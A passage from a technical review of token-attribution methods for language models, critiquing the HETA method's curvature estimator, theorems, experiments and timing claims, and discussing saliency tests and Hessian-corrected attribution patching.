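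Pramanik and colleagues describe this as a Hutchinson estimator, but that estimator would use the dot product r'Ar. S ignores the signs of the curvature, so it is 4 for each of the blocks diag(2, 2), diag(2, −2) and diag(−2, −2), although their traces differ. The expected value of S is still at least the absolute value of the trace, because the entries of r are +1 or −1 and so |r'Ar| is at most ‖Ar‖₁ for every probe.

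Estimating S takes far fewer probes than estimating a trace with mixed signs. The root mean square of one reading is at most Σℓₐ, which is at most √2 times the expected value, so the relative error with m probes is at most 1/√m. In the earlier example of a block with 4,096 eigenvalues of equal size and random sign, the rows are orthogonal and equal in length, and one probe typically gives S to within about 1 per cent. S is hardest to estimate when a block bends in a single direction. One reading then has an error of about 76 per cent, and ten probes reduce it to 24 per cent.

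Rotating the coordinate axes can change S, but it doesn't change the trace or the Frobenius norm. Consider a block whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 1. If the corresponding eigenvector lies along one coordinate axis, S is 1. If the eigenvector is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, S averages about 51. The trace, Frobenius norm and largest curvature are the same in both cases. HETA can therefore rank one token far above another only because its curvature involves more coordinates.

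The appendix defines S as the sum of the absolute entries in token i's full rows. This estimator leaves out the cross blocks, and even on the diagonal block it measures a different quantity. For a row of 4,096 entries of equal size, the absolute sum is 64 times the row's Euclidean length, while the estimator returns about 0.8 times that length, so the two differ by a factor of 80. If the cross blocks of a 512-token prompt have entries of the same size, the factor grows to about 41,000. A common factor wouldn't change a ranking by S alone, but HETA adds S to a KL divergence at a fixed weight, so the factor changes how much S contributes relative to the divergence.

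### An unreported number of probes

Pramanik and colleagues write that they report m in their experiments, but they never give its value. In the paper, m appears only as a symbol in the formula and as a setting of the algorithm. The bound of 1/√m limits the error, but scores from one probe would be considerably less reliable than scores from a hundred for tokens whose curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

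The reported running times don't help to work it out, because they are shorter than the forward passes alone should take. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds per 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens for the full method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using one A100 processor. The algorithm masks each token separately, which takes about 512 forward passes per prompt. At two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, these passes need about 3.1 quadrillion operations per prompt, or 10 seconds at the A100's peak 16-bit speed. That is 10,000 seconds per 1,000 prompts, not counting the HVPs. Reusing the computations for the tokens before the masked one would save about half.

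Pramanik and colleagues report the same time, 455 seconds, for prompts of 1,024 tokens, although these have twice as many tokens to mask and each pass takes at least twice as much arithmetic. They must have scored far fewer tokens in the timed runs or used a shortcut that isn't in the published algorithm. They also state that all the timed runs used PyTorch's fused attention, which doesn't support the second backward pass that an exact HVP needs. They may have switched it off for the curvature term, or used finite differences, but they mention neither.

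### Low rank, windows and layers

By default, HETA approximates each token's block by a matrix of rank 64 instead of using the plain estimator. It finds the block's main directions with random vectors, much as Hutch++ does. This takes at least 64 HVPs per token, so it reduces computation only if the plain estimator uses more than 64 probes. In the reported timings, it takes 330 seconds, compared with 455 for the plain estimator.

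The approximation works well if a block has a few dominant curvatures. If a block has 4,096 equal eigenvalues, the approximation keeps only 64, and S drops to about an eighth of its true value. S stays almost the same for a token whose curvature lies in a few directions, so the approximation favours such tokens. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that a flat spectrum would need a higher rank, but they don't report the spectrum of any token's block.

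The paper's error bound for this step is also too small. It limits the sum of the absolute entries of the discarded part, within one token's rows, to √d times that part's Frobenius norm. For a matrix with N entries, the correct factor is √N, and a token's rows contain d × Td entries. With d = 4,096 and T = 512, the factor should be about 93,000 instead of 64. A two-by-two matrix of ones shows the problem, because its entries sum to 4, while √2 times its Frobenius norm of 2 is only 2.83.

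The same theorem bounds the error in the masking term by dividing the shift in the predictions by μ, the smallest probability of any vocabulary entry. With 50,000 entries, μ is at most 1/50,000, so the bound is useless unless the approximation barely changes the predictions.

For prompts longer than 512 tokens, HETA works in 512-token windows that overlap by half, and averages the results where windows overlap. The algorithm rescales the gates to sum to 1 within each window. Suppose a distant window carries 1 per cent of the attention flow to the target, and one of its tokens carries half of that. This token's gate is 0.005 over the full prompt but 0.5 within its window. Windowing can therefore raise an unimportant token's gate a hundredfold because its neighbours matter even less. The error bound accounts for attention paths that leave a window but not for this rescaling.

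On Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues compute the second-order terms only in the last six of its 80 layers. It isn't clear what this means for a Hessian over input embeddings, which enter the network before the first layer. Let h be the hidden states that enter the last six layers, J their derivative with respect to the embeddings, G the Hessian of the target score with respect to h, and c_k its slope with respect to the k-th entry of h. The embedding Hessian is then

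H = J'GJ + Σₖ c_k∇²hₖ.

Computing G alone takes much less computation because it requires derivatives through only six layers. But its block for position i describes a hidden state that 74 layers of attention have already mixed with earlier tokens, so it is no longer the curvature of token i. Computing J'GJ gives curvature with respect to the embeddings, but it requires passing through all 80 layers and omits the curvature of the first 74. Neither is the Hessian in HETA's definition. The published algorithm includes the choice of layers in the formula for the gate but not in the one for S.

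The Gauss-Newton surrogate turns S into a first-order score. With two possible output tokens, the block becomes −p(1 − p)uu', where p is the target's probability and u is the gradient, with respect to token i's embedding, of the target's logit minus the other token's. S is then about 0.8p(1 − p)‖u‖₁‖u‖, which depends only on p and two norms of the gradient. Pramanik and colleagues propose the surrogate for numerical stability but don't say which experiments used it.

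### Testing the theorems

The theoretical case begins with Lemma A2.1, which concerns masking a set of tokens. Let ΔX be the change in the embeddings when one restores those tokens, and let g be the target's log-probability. If one predicts the change in g from the gradient at the masked input, the error is exactly

½|ΔX'H(ξ)ΔX|,

where ξ is some point on the straight line between the masked and the real input. This is Taylor's theorem, and it is correct. So is the upper bound that follows from it, ½‖H(ξ)‖‖ΔX‖², where ‖H‖ is the largest size of any eigenvalue.

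The lower bound, ½μ‖ΔX‖² with μ now the smallest absolute value of any eigenvalue, fails when the eigenvalues have mixed signs, as in the earlier example a² − b². In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the error is ½|Σλⱼyⱼ²|, and the proof wrongly replaces each λⱼ with the smallest |λⱼ| as if all the terms had the same sign. The bound's condition is also hard to meet, because it requires that none of the 2.1 million eigenvalues of a 512-token prompt be close to zero.

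A related bound for changing a single token uses the block's largest eigenvalue, which can be negative, so the bound can fail. For g = −x² and a step of 1 from zero, the gradient's error is 1 but the bound is −1. Using the largest absolute eigenvalue instead fixes this.

Theorem A2.2 is meant to show that HETA is more faithful than either gradients or masking alone. Pramanik and colleagues define the error of an attribution as the absolute difference between the change in g and the sum of the masked tokens' scores. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem bounds HETA's error by

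min(G, K) − βc₁ Σᵢ‖Δxᵢ‖‖Hᵢᵢ‖ − γc₃ Σᵢdᵢ + C‖ΔX‖³.

Here G is the lemma's upper bound on the gradient's error, and K is a similar bound for the masking scores. Δxᵢ is the change in token i's embedding, dᵢ is how much g falls when only token i is masked (zero if g rises), and c₁, c₃ and C are positive constants.

G shrinks with the square of the step, but the curvature term subtracted from it shrinks only in proportion to the step. For small enough steps, the subtracted term is larger than the rest and the bound is negative, which is impossible for an absolute value. For example, with one token and g = x², restoring x from 0 to t makes G equal to t². With β = 0.5, the curvature term subtracts c₁t, and C is zero because the third derivative of g is zero. The bound is then negative for every t between 0 and c₁. The theorem's main conclusion, that HETA beats both alternatives, is about these small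 steps.

The proof wrongly assumes that the curvature and masking terms always reduce the error. Both terms add a positive amount to a score, which reduces the error only if the score was too low. One of the theorem's assumptions also conflicts with the definition of S. It requires the sum of the S values to lie between two fixed multiples of Σ‖Δxᵢ‖‖Hᵢᵢ‖, which goes to zero as the step does. S does not depend on the step, so the assumption fails once the step is small enough.

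The gate causes a further problem even for a function with no curvature. Suppose masking any one of 512 tokens lowers the log-probability by 0.01 and the effects add up, so masking all of them lowers it by 5.12. For each token, S is zero, I is 0.01 if it matches the fall exactly, and the gate is 1/512 if all gates are equal. HETA's scores then add up to 0.005, about a thousandth of the real change, while the gradient's prediction is exact. This doesn't matter for ranking tokens, but the theorem is about matching the size of the change.

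Pramanik and colleagues also present HETA as the solution of a least-squares problem, in which β and γ make the scores fit the measured falls in log-probability as closely as possible. Fitting finds the best weights for the given M, S and I, but it doesn't show that those three are the right quantities to combine. The main experiments also don't use fitted weights. In the example with 512 equal tokens, the best γ would be 512, and it would change with the length of the prompt.

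Two smaller guarantees add little. The first is that a token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero, because the score is a product. In an ordinary decoder, however, softmax attention gives every earlier position some positive weight, so the gate excludes no prompt token. The second limits how much a score can change when an embedding moves slightly, but its proof holds the gate fixed, and attention weights also change with the embeddings. A third result, which does hold, is that a token's score is at least ½γMᵢδᵢ², where δᵢ is the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked. This lower bound comes entirely from the masking term.

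The Taylor identity is the part of the theory that supports using second derivatives. Unlike S, its second-order term ΔX'HΔX depends on the actual change in the embeddings, has a sign, and includes the cross blocks between the masked tokens. An HVP with ΔX as the vector gives this quantity at either end of the step and takes no more computation than S with a single probe. The result is an approximation because the Hessian in the identity is evaluated at an unknown point ξ, but the error shrinks with the cube of the step size.

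## What HETA's experiments show about the curvature term

In Pramanik and colleagues' experiments, HETA's curvature term performs poorly as an attribution score on its own, but the full method does worse without it in most tests. The size of the benefit is uncertain because several of the reported numbers conflict with the metrics' definitions or with one another. Only one experiment replaces curvature with a first-order quantity, even though that comparison matters most for judging whether second derivatives help.

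### Models, prompts and metrics

The experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J-6B, Phi-3-Medium (14B), and Llama-3.1-70B. Most prompts come from three public datasets. In LongRA, distracting sentences separate two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". TellMeWhy contains questions about why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio the model continues a biography.

Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs. Each consists of a passage from a story summary, a science passage, and a question that the science passage answers. The labels are the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as needed for the answer. Two human experts checked 200 paragraphs and found that about 93 per cent of the labelled tokens were correct, and that the labels included about 88 per cent of the tokens that should have been labelled. The labels therefore seem good enough for comparing methods.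 A bigger weakness is that the science passage always comes second, next to the question, which gives an advantage to any method that favours recent tokens. The experiments have no control that scores tokens by position alone.

The metric for these paragraphs is Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA). It is the total score of the labelled tokens minus the total score of the story passage, after the scores are rescaled to sum to 1 over both passages. If the story passage has 60 tokens and the science passage has 40, three of them labelled, then equal scores for every token give a DSA of 0.03 − 0.60 = −0.57. The maximum is 1, when the labelled tokens receive the entire score.

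AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the target's probability as tokens are deleted in order of decreasing score, so a higher value is better.

Soft-NC and Soft-NS instead mask tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the definitions for GPT-like models. The scores must be between 0 and 1. To compute Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness), one sets each embedding to zero with a probability equal to its token's score and measures how far the prediction moves, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Soft-NC is this distance divided by the distance when every embedding is zero. For Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency), one keeps each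 embedding with a probability equal to its token's score. Soft-NS is 1 minus the corresponding ratio, or zero if that is negative.

Both metrics depend on the average size of the scores as well as on which tokens have high scores. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan found that random scores, which kept 80 words on average, had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while IG, which kept 18, had 0.089. They then raised each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods kept the same expected share of words. With this correction, random scores came last on the same dataset.

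Pramanik and colleagues don't use such a correction or describe how they rescale HETA's scores to between 0 and 1. Dropping a component of HETA changes the spread of its scores, so part of any resulting change in Soft-NC may come from masking more or fewer tokens.

### The lead over other methods

On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the best of the nine other methods and 1.87 for IG. HETA has a similar lead on LongRA with the other three models, and it also has the highest DSA for all four models.

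HETA's lead is far smaller with ordinary deletion. On the same model and dataset, its AOPC is 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT (a method based on optimal transport) and 0.52 for IG. The standard deviation across runs is up to 0.04, so the difference between HETA and GiLOT could be due to chance.

The Soft-NC values are puzzlingly large. *ReAGent* (2024), whose version of the metrics Pramanik and colleagues adopt, reports the logarithm of the ratio between each score and the score of random attributions, so zero means no better than random. HETA's tables seem to use this scale, because they contain negative values, which the unconverted metrics can't produce. With natural logarithms, a value of 10.3 means about 30,000 times the random score. On film reviews, Huang and Chan measured an unconverted Soft-NC of 0.005 for random attributions. Even from a baseline that low, a value of 10.3 would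 require moving the prediction about 150 times as far as blanking the whole prompt does. The baseline for GPT-J on LongRA could be lower, but it would have to be lower by orders of magnitude.

The main comparison omits the gradient norm, a serious omission because Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes beats IG by a wide margin. A plain token gradient appears in only one experiment, which replaces internal activations at the highest-scoring tokens with activations from a reference run. On GPT-J, the rank correlation between token scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for the gradient. Removing HETA's attention gate lowered its correlation to 0.53. The experiment didn't test HETA without curvature, so it can't show how much of the remaining lead over the gradient comes from second derivatives.

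### Curvature alone and HETA without curvature

Pramanik and colleagues varied β, the weight on curvature, from 0 to 1 and gave the remaining weight to masking. When β = 0, HETA's score does not include curvature.

The HETA paper measures noise sensitivity by adding random noise to the embeddings and averaging the standard deviation of each token's score. The rank correlation in the table compares a sentence's token scores with those of its active or passive rephrasing. F1 measures the overlap between the highest-scoring tokens and the labelled ones.

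| Weight on curvature, β | Faithfulness error | Noise sensitivity | Active/passive rank correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.124 | 0.041 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.254 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Adding curvature at equal weight improves three of the four measures, most of all the agreement between active and passive sentences. Curvature without masking gives the worst result on every measure and is about four times as sensitive to noise as masking.

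Pramanik and colleagues write that "dropping the Hessian term notably increases sensitivity", but their table shows a small fall, from 0.025 to 0.022. They don't report the size of the added noise. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, since halving every score halves their standard deviation. The fourfold difference is therefore hard to interpret unless both versions use the same normalisation.

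The other main ablation is on GPT-J and averages over the datasets.

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Masking only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and masking, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and masking, equal gates | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

This table does not isolate the effect of curvature, because it has no row for the gate and masking together without curvature. In their discussion, Pramanik and colleagues credit curvature with most of the Soft-NC result because the value drops from 9.78 to 3.12 or 2.23 without it. But the two versions with those lower values each lack a second component, since the gate-only version has no masking term and the masking-only version apparently has no gate.

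It isn't clear whether "curvature only" and "masking only" include the gate. In the noise and rephrasing tests, versions with these names have exactly the same results as β = 1 and β = 0, and the formula keeps the gate at both settings.

The DSA values are hard to explain whether or not the single-term versions include the gate. For a single prompt, adding two sets of nonnegative scores and rescaling the total to 1 gives a weighted average of the two rescaled sets, so the DSA of the combination must lie between the two separate DSAs. The reported DSA is 2.97 for curvature alone and 2.74 for masking alone. If these versions have no gate, combining the two terms without it should give a value in between, but the reported value is 1.68. If they do have the gate, full HETA should lie in that range, but its value is 4.70. An average over many prompts can fall outside the range if the term with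 the larger total score is consistently the better one, or consistently the worse one, but this effect would have to be very strong to produce the reported gaps.

The last two rows of the table compare removing the gate with giving every token an equal gate. Equal gates multiply all the scores by the same number, which changes neither their order nor their shares of the total, so both versions should have the same DSA, F1 and rank correlation, apart from noise. The DSAs, 1.68 and 1.54, are close enough, given a standard deviation of up to 0.2. But F1 is 0.79 without the gate and 0.74 with equal gates, and the rank correlation is 0.68 and 0.61, although the standard deviation for these measures is supposedly below 0.04. Differences of this size elsewhere in the ablations are therefore weak evidence.

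A third set of experiments removes one component at a time and averages the results over all four models. One of its tests, Causal Pass@5, copies internal value vectors from a prompt containing the evidence into a matched prompt without it, then checks whether any of the five highest-scoring tokens belongs to the evidence. Counterfactual AOPC deletes tokens in order of score after replacing the answer with a plausible wrong one. Span-F1 compares the highest-scoring tokens with all the tokens labelled as supporting an answer.

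| Version | Causal Pass@5 | Counterfactual AOPC | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

These are the clearest results in favour of the curvature term. Removing it worsens each measure by 0.09 to 0.10, about half of HETA's lead over ReAGent, the strongest other method in this comparison. Removing masking or the gate worsens the results more, and HETA without curvature still beats all nine other methods. Curvature also helps in two practical tests. In one, Pramanik and colleagues hid the lowest-scoring 60 per cent of tokens before a fact-checking question. Full HETA raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the version without curvature raised it by 2.5.

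### Squared gradients and approximate curvature

Even if HETA performs worse without its curvature term, second derivatives may not be necessary, because a gradient term might work as well. Pramanik and colleagues tested this possibility once, by replacing the curvature term with squared gradients on 1,000 examples. AOPC fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.81, while the running time fell from 455 to 240 seconds.

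This result favours curvature, but squared gradients and second derivatives have different scales, and Pramanik and colleagues don't mention choosing a new β after the replacement. If the squared gradients were much larger or smaller than the curvature values, one term could have dominated the other at the fixed weight. The F1 of 0.81 is also no better than the 0.82 that HETA achieved with β = 0, which suggests that the gradient term contributed nothing useful at that weight.

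The "full" method in this comparison may also have used the optional Gauss-Newton surrogate, which is close to a squared gradient. A fairer test would fix the choice of Hessian, tune the weight of each term on one set of prompts, and compare both versions on another.

Approximating the Hessian usually lowers quality slightly. On GPT-J with 2,048 tokens, the rank-64 approximation reduces AOPC from 0.60 to 0.58, and using only the last six layers reduces it to 0.55. Splitting the prompt into windows reduces it to 0.56. But when the prompt is split into windows, switching from exact to low-rank curvature raises AOPC from 0.56 to 0.59 and DSA from 4.40 to 4.58. At 1,024 tokens, the same switch raises AOPC from 0.55 to 0.58.

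Low-rank curvature could help by removing noise, but then it should help without windows too. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to smaller errors at the window boundaries, but don't explain how the low-rank approximation would reduce them. The gains are small, though they exceed the standard deviation of 0.02 reported for the longer prompts. These results don't show that a more accurate Hessian produces better attributions.

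### Scores that do not fit their definitions

HETA's DSA values range from 4.25 on Phi-3 to 5.10 on Llama, but its scores are never negative, and by definition DSA can't exceed 1 for such scores. It can exceed 1 for methods with negative scores. For example, scores of 3 and −2 sum to 1, and a DSA that adds the first and subtracts the second is 5. If HETA's values are percentages, a DSA of 5.10 is only 0.051 on the original scale. The earlier workshop paper by Pramanik and colleagues defines DSA the same way, so a change in definition between versions doesn't explain the values.

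HETA's average Soft-NC in the GPT-J ablation also doesn't match the main results. The main results give 10.3 for LongRA, 9.2 for TellMeWhy and 3.8 for WikiBio, an average of 7.77, while the ablation gives 9.78 as the average over datasets. Some difference is normal because the ablation uses 1,000 randomly chosen examples per dataset, but the reported standard deviation is below 0.2. The main-results average for LongRA and TellMeWhy alone would be 9.75.

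The classical deletion results on GPT-J are also inconsistent. Each method gets one score for deleting the most important tokens first and another for deleting the least important first, and a third measure is supposed to give the gap between them. IG scores 40.8 and 43.2, a gap of −2.4, but its reported gap is 0.35. ContextCite, which estimates effects by deleting parts of the prompt, scores 41.7 and 42.5, a gap of −0.8, but its reported gap is 0.45. Taking absolute values doesn't resolve this, because IG would then have the larger gap, while the reported gap is larger for ContextCite.

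These mismatches prevent a reader from converting the reported gains into a share of attribution or a known change in the model's prediction, but they don't show that curvature is useless.

### Running time and memory

The earlier estimate showed that GPT-J's reported running time is too short for masking 512 tokens one at a time, and the other models' times are also too short. The table shows how many complete forward passes an A100 could perform in each model's reported time at its peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

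| Model | Prompt length | Seconds per example | Passes that fit | Passes for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 512 | 0.455 | 23 | 512 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 0.455 | 12 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,024 | 0.31 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Phi-3 14B | 1,024 | 0.52 | 6 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2,048 | 2.36 | 3 | 2,048 |

The full method, the low-rank version and the version that uses only some layers (305 seconds per 1,000 examples) each have the same GPT-J time at 512 and 1,024 tokens. The AOPC values also match, even though the last version uses six layers at one length and four at the other.

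One possible explanation is that the stated lengths are upper limits and the actual prompts were much shorter. The stories shown in the paper have about 40 to 60 words. At peak speed, masking every token of a 100-token prompt would fit into GPT-J's 0.455 seconds. But splitting a short prompt into 512-token windows wouldn't save time, and Pramanik and colleagues report that windows reduced GPT-J's time from 455 to 295 seconds at the 1,024-token setting.

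Pramanik and colleagues also do not explain their memory figures for Llama-3.1-70B. They report a peak of 74.5 gigabytes on a single 80-gigabyte A100, but the model's weights alone take 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, could make the model fit. Huang and Chan used 4-bit weights to run a model of the same size on the same type of processor. Pramanik and colleagues mention neither quantisation nor storing part of the model off the A100.

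The HETA paper links to a public code repository and describes scripts that reproduce every table. Running the scripts could answer many of these questions, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of December 2026. Huang and Chan's comparison doesn't include HETA.

### Finding a password in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of test, in which the relevant part of the prompt is known in advance. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and ask for the password at the end. After checking that the model answers correctly, they score every input token for its contribution to the answer. The "hit ratio" is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

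The test judges the scores without using labels from other language models or masking tokens, but the hit ratio depends heavily on the amount of irrelevant text. In the tests on Llama-2-7B, the relevant parts contain about 75 tokens at every prompt length. If each of these tokens scores ten times as much as each irrelevant one, the ranking is perfect, yet the hit ratio is 45 per cent for a 1,000-token prompt and only 16 per cent for a 4,000-token prompt.

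The published ratios can be converted into the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an irrelevant one. The table includes AT2, which uses a linear model, and Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which Zhang and colleagues propose. ABO learns how much extra attention each input token should receive to make the target more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of these additions small.

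| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant/irrelevant score, 1,000 tokens | Relevant/irrelevant score, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the falling hit ratios as a collapse in accuracy. The gradient methods do get worse, and at 4,000 tokens they barely distinguish the password sentence from the surrounding text. For AT2 and ABO, however, relevant tokens stand out slightly more in the longer prompt, and the ratio falls because there are four times as many tokens.

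A second experiment depends only on how the tokens are ranked by score. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6 per cent using the gradient norm and 81.7 per cent using ABO. With 95 per cent removed, accuracy was 10.1 per cent using the gradient norm and 51.2 per cent using ABO. The gradient norm was therefore good at finding tokens that could be removed with little loss of accuracy, but poor at picking out the few that mattered most.

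None of the methods in these tests uses second derivatives. Pramanik and colleagues didn't run HETA on the password test, where its curvature term could be a disadvantage. Masking an irrelevant token should barely change the answer, so the masking term should be close to zero. The curvature term is a sum of absolute values, so it adds a positive amount for every irrelevant token whose block isn't exactly zero, and these amounts can't cancel over thousands of tokens. HETA's windows could make this worse, because the gates sum to 1 in each window, even those with only irrelevant text. Running HETA with β = 0 and β = 0.5 on the same prompts would show whether curvature helps to find the password or spreads the score over the text around it.

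## Curvature along a real replacement: correcting attribution patching

HETA's curvature term sums absolute values over random directions, so it can't show whether a given change would raise or lower the target score. If the replacement is known in advance, one Hessian-vector product along it gives a signed estimate of the effect. Researchers have mostly tested this on a model's internal activations, as a correction to attribution patching, but the same formula applies to input embeddings.

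### Activation patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching measures how much one internal component contributes to an output. It starts from two matched prompts, such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and the same sentence with the names changed. One runs the model on the first prompt again, but sets a single component, such as an attention head, to the value it had on the second prompt. If the component's activation changes from a to a + δ, its effect is

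Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a),

where f is now the target score as a function of that one activation.

Every component needs its own forward pass on every prompt, so *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that k components and n prompts take on the order of nk passes. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast substitute. It estimates Δ by ∇f(a)·δ for all components, using a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

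Attribution patching can get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares its estimates with measured effects in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one model, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted that "directional perturbations" would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their measured effect was negative.

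### Adding the quadratic term

Taylor's theorem splits the true effect into three parts:

Δ = ∇f(a)·δ + ½δ'Hδ + Φ,

where H is the Hessian of f at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first part. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes one Hessian-vector product, Hδ, and a dot product with δ. The remainder is

Φ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δ'[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt.

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the bracket has norm at most L₃t‖δ‖. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives the bound stated earlier, |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

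Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and let f = −x + 2xy − ½x²y. The replacement moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so δ = (1, 1). The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so attribution patching predicts an effect of −1. The Hessian there is [0 2; 2 0], so Hδ = (2, 2) and ½δ'Hδ = 2. The corrected estimate is +1, which has the right sign but is twice the true effect of +0.5. The Hessian's trace is zero, so even a perfect estimate of the trace would miss this curvature.

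For large replacements, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and HVP at the start of each:

Σₖ [∇f(aₖ)·δ/K + δ'H(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + kδ/K and k running from 0 to K − 1.

Each step has a remainder of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), and there are K steps, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the example, two steps contribute 0 and 0.625, which reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.125. Five steps reduce it to 0.02.

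A single gradient halfway along the path can capture the quadratic term without second derivatives. In this example, the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) also gives 0.625. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect at the readout of their models. IG uses gradients at many points on the path.

### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is

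R = |δ'Hδ| / (2|∇f(a)·δ|),

the size of the correction relative to the size of the original estimate. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. The error of attribution patching is ½δ'Hδ + Φ, so its size differs from |½δ'Hδ| by at most |Φ|. Dividing by |∇f(a)·δ| shows that the relative error lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δ'Hδ|), provided α is below 1.

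In the worked example, R is 2 and the remainder is a quarter of the quadratic term, so the relative error should be between 1.5 and 2.5, and it is 1.5. If R is above 1 and the correction and the estimate have opposite signs, the correction reverses the sign of the estimate.

On Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components, including 89 per cent of those with errors above 50 per cent. But only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better when the smallest effects were left out. The area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 on all components and above 0.97 in each of the top three quartiles of effect size.

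The proposed workflow is to run attribution patching on every component, flag those with a high score and correct only those. On GPT-2 in a name-completion task, Zhang and Wang report that this achieves 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation. However, the score contains δ'Hδ, so computing it already gives the one-step correction. Flagging can save work only when the next step takes more computation than the score, as a multi-step correction or an actual patch might.

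### Results on fourteen model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2 with 9 billion, using three tasks. In the names task, the model completes sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. In the years task, it must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the facts task, it completes factual statements. The replacement activations come from a prompt with swapped names in the names task, and from a prompt with a random token in the third position in the other two. The target score is the log-probability of the correct next token.

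The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. A dash means there is no result.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | IG, 10 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2 | years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M | names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
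| Pythia-410M | years | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Pythia-410M | facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
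| Llama-3.1-8B | years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

One step reduces the error in 13 of the 14 cases, and five steps reduce it in all 13 cases with a result. The largest improvements from five steps are on the names task, at 84 per cent on GPT-2 and 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement on facts is small for every model.

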